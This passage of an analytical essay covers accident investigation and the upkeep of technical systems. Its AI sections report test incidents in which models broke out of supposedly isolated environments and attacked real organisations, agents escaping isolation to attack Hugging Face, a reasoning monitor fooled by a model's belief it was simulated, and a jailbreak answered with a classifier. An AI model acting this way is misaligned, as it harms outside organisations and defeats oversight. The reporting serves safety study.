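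Better upkeep might not have been enough. Engineers had designed the scrubber and flare for much smaller releases, so even in working order this equipment could have handled only part of the gas. Cooling the tank would probably have helped more, by giving the workers time.

Scientists working for the Indian government, led by Srinivasa Varadarajan, reported in 1985 that the conditions for the accident were inherent in the plant. They criticised the plant for needlessly storing so much of the chemical for so long, for its poor instruments, and for having no quick way to dispose of an unstable batch. Constant upkeep was essential because the plant was designed to store the chemical in bulk. A plant that used the chemical as fast as it made it would have had far less to cool, neutralise or burn.

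Union Carbide claimed that a worker had deliberately put water in the tank. The company had an obvious interest in this explanation. Even if the claim was true, sabotage would not explain why so many safeguards were unavailable.

### Hindsight and the choice of a cause

Investigators know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The Army's Patriot office treated the clock problem as a minor item in a list of software improvements because it had not yet caused anyone to lose a target. After Dhahran, the 20-hour calculation seems an obvious thing to have done. Judging the office fairly would require knowing how many other reports of small faults it received that month and how many proved harmless.

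Hindsight can also affect decisions about punishment. The Army board that examined the loss of the F/A-18 recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it believed he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this a plain case of hindsight bias. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quotes the pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, as saying he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

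Investigators also have to decide how far back to look. The aircraft's silent IFF, the rules for classifying targets, the crew's training and the decision to borrow an automatic mode from Safeguard all contributed to the Tornado's loss. Which one an investigator calls the cause depends partly on what that investigator can change, so the share of accidents officially attributed to "human error" is a poor measure of how often people are the main problem.

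People may draw lessons from an accident before there is an investigation to rely on. In March 2026, three US F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented the event as a warning about AI systems, while noting that both governments had acknowledged friendly fire without explaining how it happened. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. That classification does not establish whether training, maintenance or design was at fault, so the incident can't yet count as evidence for any of these causes.

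### The successes that go uncounted

Accident reports rarely show how often operators prevented the same kind of accident. Suppose that in 2003 Patriot crews let two wrongful engagements through. If they stopped 18 others, they missed 10% of them, and if they stopped none, they missed 100%. Investigators would have the same two accidents to study in either case, and the public reports on Patriot do not give the number of wrongful engagements that crews stopped.

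The BEA studied thirteen earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The crews kept control on all of them, but many had not followed the official procedure. Because they kept control anyway, a weakness in training did not become obvious until another crew reacted badly.

A single accident can still disprove an assumption. The accident involving one Patriot battery disproved the Army's belief that nobody would run the system long enough for the clock error to matter.

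The crew of Qantas Flight 32 saved their aircraft after an engine burst shortly after take-off from Singapore in November 2010. Fragments cut wiring and damaged the Airbus A380's fuel and hydraulic systems. The pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings before they prepared to land. They returned safely, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the failure to a badly made oil pipe and found that the crew had worked as a competent team.

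The A380 crew's circumstances were much better than those of the Air France crew. The plane remained controllable, so they had nearly two hours before they had to land. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two who were there to carry out checks, whereas the Air France captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. The flight shows what skilled people can do with time and help, but it is a selected case. Investigators studied it because an engine had exploded, and they may never examine a flight in which a pilot notices a false reading and calmly corrects for it.

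## AI systems in use: the people who configure and supervise them

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Like the Patriot battery at Dhahran, the test setup was safe only under a condition that nobody was checking. Here the condition was that the models had no internet access, which the people running the tests thought was true.

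### Tests with an open internet connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses them to find out what a model can do before release. An outside contractor, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models ran without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, so that the tests would measure their full abilities. Running models without these safeguards is safe only if they can't reach real systems.

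Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that the machines used in the exercises couldn't reach the internet, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live connection. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. In one exercise, Irregular gave a fictional company a name that matched a real website.

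Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with that name in four separate runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the hosting service's security checks removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

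The open connection was a latent condition. When a model solved the exercise inside the test environment, nobody had a reason to discover that it could have gone outside. Someone would have had to test the isolation itself to find the connection, just as a mechanic has to test a backup part that normally does nothing.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

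A fourth incident had gone unnoticed for even longer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January, but the first search missed the records of the attack. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

According to Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, the runs in these four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Someone watching one of these runs could therefore have had hours to stop it, but they would have had to be watching the right one. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At five minutes per record, one person would need nearly six years of full-time work to read them all.

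Anthropic therefore used software for its wider search, which covered about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused external tests of this kind while it added others. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

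- Check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- State which targets and actions the exercise allows.
- Run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond those limits.

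Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if someone configures the machine wrongly. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model that finds a connection may treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but another, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic already understood these incidents, so the monitors will probably do worse on new ones.

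### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Anthropic began its search because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Someone checking that the environment was set up as intended might therefore have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

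OpenAI could have acted earlier. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar points out that OpenAI acknowledged in its report that an internal team had seen the agents communicating without authorisation in late May (Casar (2026)). Nobody escalated the matter, and the attack came about six weeks later. Gaube and colleagues' questions about oversight help to show what went wrong. The team noticed the communication but either didn't understand its importance or had no effective way to report it, and a better detector would not have solved either problem.

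Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had also seen unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained that Anthropic's reply answered neither question, and argued that nothing in it suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had described its search as proactive. This is true in that no victim had complained, but the search began only after another company's disclosure, which supports Casar's criticism.

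### Operator error or the model's behaviour

In July, Anthropic thought the models were not the main problem, even though they had carried out the attacks over the open connection. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had acted accordingly.

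By September Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model from points partway through. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

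Anthropic also simulated a wrongly configured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The operators' mistake was the same each time, so the difference must come from the models. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

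Other results support the original explanation. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The two explanations are compatible, because either proper isolation or a more cautious model could have prevented the attacks. In a safety test, however, the operators have the greater responsibility, because they don't yet know how the model will behave and can't rely on it to behave well. Even the research model that stopped its own attack usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. For a product on general sale, the developer has more responsibility for the model's conduct, since few customers could isolate it completely.

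A model's conduct may also depend on how well its training tasks are maintained. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, and a model can learn to cheat if a task is broken or rewards the wrong thing. In August Anthropic suspected that flawed tasks had contributed to the incidents. Its September investigation found no definitive cause. Biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which counts against flawed tasks as an explanation.

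Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the tests, analysed the results and chose what to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that information about AI and its risks has come mainly from the companies that make it. Anthropic's later account is more believable because it is more damaging to the company's product than the first. Anthropic has also published the record of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check part of the analysis. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the speed of the company's research and is separate from that investigation.

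### How people supervise coding agents

Most people who oversee AI agents are using them to write software, and they decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, make this decision. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically.

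| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions to those with about 750. The second compares users with about 10 sessions to more experienced ones. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

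Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still supervising the agent, and may have learned when it needs supervision.

The figures fit that view, but they don't show that experienced users catch more errors, or even as many. Suppose a user objects to one action in every twenty turns. The user can refuse that action if the agent asks for permission, but has to interrupt if approval is automatic. The interruption rate would therefore rise when people switched to automatic approval, even if they were no more attentive.

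Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Users who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, so the figures don't necessarily show how any one person changed.

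Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. They may have refused exactly the requests that deserved refusal, or they may have refused 7% at random and let through about 93% of the harmful ones. Someone would have to know which requests were harmful to tell the difference.

People seem to supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step is impractical when there are many. In Claude Code, the model made up some of the difference by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an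 agent can only ask about a problem it has recognised, and Mythos 5 treated its own mistaken conclusion as settled and carried on.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Claude itself made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and both agents and their users have changed since then.

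Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions could be entirely appropriate, since a better agent needs less correction, but it would also happen if people had stopped paying attention.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Software companies keep unusually good records of one kind of oversight, the review of code changes. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits the change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product. The records show who reviewed each change and whether they commented on it.

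*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which they submitted 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and the company attributed about 90% of new changes to AI.

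The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
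| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 by the end. On these percentages, the number that nobody else reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment from a person rose much more slowly than the total, from 39 to about 65.

These results look more like a shortage of time than a loss of skill. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers also did not simply trust AI more than they trusted their colleagues. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer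 from first review to completion.

As the company cleared the backlog, average delays fell mainly because more changes bypassed detailed human review, not because reviewers worked faster. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI tools approve some of these changes. Before the rise in output, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

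Quality did not obviously drop, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier. These measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and a security weakness may do no damage for years. AI reviewers may also have caught the same errors as human reviewers, which would make less human review harmless, but the study didn't measure how many errors either kind of reviewer found.

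The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so this is more independent evidence than a company's account of its own product. But the company is anonymous and its data are private, so other researchers can't check the results. Because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry. The strain on reviewers may be less severe at companies where output grows more slowly.

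Public records give partial evidence of how often people review AI-assisted changes to software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period studied, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it.

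People who ran whole fleets of agents had the lowest review rates: someone else reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, which was already lower than most. The drop should therefore be measured from 50%, not 80%. Some reviews may also have taken place in conversations that left no formal record.

### A competent reviewer with too much to review

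An employer who finds that overseers are missing errors may decide to train them. Training will help if they lack skill rather than time.

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 100 changes a month carefully. Ten of the changes are harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, so two get through. The workload then doubles to 200 changes, of which 20 are harmful. If the reviewer reads half of them as carefully as before and approves the rest unread, the reviewer catches 8 harmful changes and misses 12. The share missed has risen from 20% to 60%, although the reviewer is no less competent.

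The employer could respond in several ways:

| Response | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 |
| Train the reviewer to catch 90% | 11 |
| Have the reviewer read the riskier half, if it contains 80% of the harmful changes | about 7 |
| Hire an equally good second reviewer for the other half | 4 |

Training helps least here because it has no effect on the changes that nobody reads. It would help much more if reviewers had time to read everything but caught only 30% of the errors. The reviewer could also skim all 200 changes in the time it takes to read half of them, which might be better or worse depending on how much accuracy falls with speed.

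Organisations can lack the capacity to check everything and also misjudge what they do check. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating simulated training tasks faster than it could check them. After pausing changes for about a month to deal with the backlog, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. Those reviewers may have needed better criteria or more expertise, though a long queue also gives reviewers a reason to dismiss warnings quickly.

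An employer could separate the two causes by planting known errors in the work and giving the same reviewers a normal workload one week and half that workload another week. If they catch many more errors with the lighter load, they need more time. If they miss the same errors in both weeks, more time won't help, and the cause may be automation bias or a lack of skill.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan their capacity to review code as carefully as their capacity to write it, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. In the example, choosing these changes well can prevent nearly half of the extra harm without new staff. But the benefit depends on identifying the riskier changes before anyone has read them. If the high-risk half contained only 50% of the harmful changes, the reviewer would stop 8 of the 20, no more than by choosing changes at random.

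## AI systems in use: monitoring, updates and supply

An AI system can get worse after an organisation approves it, even if reviewers have plenty of time to check its work. An unchanged copy of a model will treat the same input in much the same way years later, but the inputs change, and the supplier can alter or withdraw the model.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model reads each patient's record and calculates a risk score, and a high score sets off an alert. Upkeep of this system involves several jobs:

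- **Watching the inputs.** If the laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the model will receive wrong numbers and still produce normal-looking scores.
- **Watching the results.** Staff have to compare the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, or they won't notice model drift.
- **Re-testing after each update.** This includes updates to the record system that feeds the model.
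- **Keeping logs.** A useful log records what the model received, which version was running, what it produced and what staff did. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a change in results came from the patients or from an update.
- **Testing the stop mechanism.** Staff have to try the off switch regularly because, like any idle safeguard, it can fail unnoticed.
- **Securing the supply.** The hospital needs continued access to the model, computers to run it and people who understand it.

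### How models get worse with age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure drift systematically. They collected 32 sets of dated records covering the weather in Basel, delays at 15 US airports, waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the prices of 11 shares. They trained four standard types of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, on each set, which gave 128 combinations.

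They then simulated thousands of deployments. In each one, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from some time later. They measured ageing by comparing the model's error at that later time with its error when new:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error when new

A value of 2 means that the average squared error has doubled. The error grew with age in 91% of the combinations, even though Vela and colleagues had chosen only data without abrupt changes and models that worked well at first. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to deteriorate, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between the best and worst results widened, which someone tracking only the average would miss.

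Changes in the data therefore did not reliably predict which models would fail. A hospital that monitors only the input data may see nothing unusual while its model gets worse. Retraining every model on a fixed schedule would be too late for some and unnecessary for others, like the fixed overhauls that airlines once gave to parts that did not wear out.

The 91% figure measures how often models got worse, not by how much. The 128 results also cover a narrow range of subjects, because 26 of the 32 datasets concern airport delays or share prices. The models were small, and each predicted a single number. The study provides little evidence about how a large language model's performance changes over time, or about deployments in which people change their behaviour in response to the model.

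There is much less evidence from models in real use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that hospital staff monitored for 19 weeks after its introduction. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with COVID-19 higher than a random patient without it, averaged about 0.70 and varied between 0.66 and 0.74. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A hospital that checked this model only once and found 0.66 could not have told whether its performance was declining or only temporarily low.

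Small hospitals have particular difficulty detecting a decline in a model's performance because they see few cases. Suppose the share of sepsis cases a model catches falls from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual level of statistical significance, a hospital would need about 390 sepsis cases from before the change and 390 from after it. A hospital with 100 cases a year would need almost four years to collect the second group. Emory Healthcare, a group of hospitals in Atlanta, recorded 1,880 cases in two months of one recent study, so it could collect 390 in less than two weeks.

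### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a medical AI model that did worse in use than its developer reported is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on their own patients, and found that the model was poor at separating patients with sepsis from the rest.

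Later tests gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported from its own tests at three sites. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order comes too late to be much help.

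These tests mostly compared hospitals with one another rather than following one hospital over time, although people often cite the case as an example of drift. The model may never have worked well at some of the hospitals. Either way, a hospital can't tell from the supplier's figures how well the model works on its own patients, so it has to measure that itself.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version running in the background on the same patients.

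| Health system | AUROC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences between patients. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated cases, and the model seems better at recognising infections that patients already have on arrival than ones they develop in hospital. But the table also shows how much depends on local staff. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the screen would have shown no sign of a problem.

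The last column depends partly on how quickly the laboratory can produce a routine blood count, which varies between hospitals. In a patient's first hour, the model can't give a reliable score without that result. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no result. If Michigan's alerts catch 60% of the remaining 70%, they catch about 42% of all its sepsis cases. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded cases without an alert, since those patients are already very ill when they arrive.

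All four health systems adjusted the model before they used it, so the study can't show how well it works at a hospital that doesn't adjust it. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. The model's alerts can also distort its evaluation, because the study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

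By August 2025, three years after the better second version of Epic's sepsis model came out, 95 healthcare organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the first, according to Epic.

### Which hospitals test their models

*Local testing* means checking a model on data from the place that uses it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a survey of US hospitals on whether they test predictive models for accuracy and for bias, such as raising more false alarms for patients of one race than another. The survey also asked whether hospitals evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. These are the shares that did so for all or most of their models in 2024, among hospitals that use such models:

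| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The overall testing rates had risen from 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias a year earlier. Hospitals in larger systems accounted for the improvement in accuracy testing. Their rate rose from 66% to 76%, while the rate among independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%, which could be chance. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a separate analysis in which local testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models.

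Identical software can therefore receive very different upkeep, as the same fighter aircraft did in different air forces. However, independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems). Together, the two sets of figures show that about a fifth of all hospitals in each group use predictive AI without reporting that they have tested most of it for accuracy. Some hospitals that lack the staff to test a model may be right not to use one.

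The figures for larger systems may also overstate how much testing their hospitals do. The survey counted a test on data from "your hospital or health system", so a chain could test a model once on its combined records and report that every member had tested it. A combined result can hide a hospital where the model works badly. The survey also relied on hospitals' own reports, about half of the hospitals didn't respond, and it didn't ask how good the tests were.

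In 2024, 82% of hospitals reported testing at least a few of their AI models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", leaving about 3% that said they had tested none. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The rise may partly reflect who filled in the survey. But a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model would struggle to find out from the developer what changed in the last update.

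Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check financial models. The comparison holds only if each group has a distinct job. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring case in which there was a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility.

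Money for this work is limited, especially at small hospitals. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their computing, quality and safety budgets on the governance and safety of AI, while small hospitals planned to spend 2.3% (Advisory Board, 2025). If a small hospital's budget for these areas were $5 million, 2.3% would be $115,000, perhaps enough for one specialist. Logs also seem to be weak. Only 22% of hospitals were highly confident that they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of an AI system within 30 days (Black Book Research, *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, 2025).

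The number of systems to look after is growing quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 32% of hospitals used generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, in 2024, and another 25% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that the actual share in 2025 was 77%. Hospitals with AI used it for more than nine purposes on average.

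Generative AI is also harder to test. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but checking an AI-written clinical note requires knowing what the patient and doctor said. Everson and colleagues found some sign of caution among hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly. In 2024, these hospitals were as likely to be planning to introduce generative AI as to be using it already. Hospitals that did only one kind of testing were more than three times as likely to be using it as to be planning to introduce it.

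### When a supplier changes or withdraws a model

A hospital can lose access to a model even after testing it thoroughly. On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to it and to another model, Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic explains that it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news item, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but doesn't name a source for the figure.

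The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic added it because Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but would also flag more legitimate coding work. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notification, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

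A company with a coding agent built on Fable 5 would have had to choose a replacement on 12 June, repeat its tests, and check that its monitors and permission limits still suited a model that makes different mistakes. On 1 July it would have had to decide whether to return to Fable 5, and it could no longer have safely relied on its June test results. Any new test of "Fable 5" would measure a mixture of two models, in proportions that depended on how often the company's own work triggered the classifier.

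IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, did repeat its tests. It recorded a fall in the debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9 and in the score for reorganising code from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for switching too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these scores, and such a large fall is surprising if a capable older model was answering the blocked requests. Even so, the company in the example would have had to test its own work to know whether it was affected.

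A short test would not have shown that the update was safe either. If an update causes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 tasks, a test of 200 tasks has only an 18% chance of revealing it.

The terms of supply also changed. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reports that subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and would then have to buy credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July after complaints, and that an Anthropic engineer said the model would return to ordinary subscriptions when "capacity allows". Some users can therefore lose access to a model because of a shortage of computing power, even when the model works and the government permits it.

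The suspension of Fable 5 probably did little harm, because the model had not been available long enough for many organisations to depend on it. The same order would have been much more disruptive for a model that had been in use for a year. Most users can stop work when they lose a model, but the loss is dangerous if the model was a safeguard, such as one that monitors other agents. A 19-day suspension puts a safeguard out of service for about 5% of the year, and any agents that keep running during that time are unmonitored.

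Cursor's users had more warning. Cursor is a program for writing software that lets developers choose between AI models from several suppliers. Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia describe how SpaceX agreed in June to pay $60 billion for the company that makes it and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it.

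OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that it strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Neither the model nor Cursor had broken down, so a customer could have monitored both perfectly and still had no warning until the notice arrived.

Developers had 76 days to adapt. IDC notes that they could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. They would avoid most of the re-testing because the model would be the same, but they would have to pay for and manage the access themselves. Those who chose a different supplier's model would have to repeat their tests, and their reviewers would have to learn what its mistakes look like. Cursor would also no longer receive OpenAI's new models, starting with GPT-6 Astra.

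### Upkeep of software and upkeep of machines

A machine's owner usually has some protection against losing a supplier. An air force that can't get spare parts still has its aircraft, and can keep some flying by taking parts from the rest. When the contractors left Afghanistan, the number of working Black Hawks took weeks to fall by half. A model that runs on the supplier's computers can become unavailable to every customer within hours, though it can also return as quickly, without repairs.

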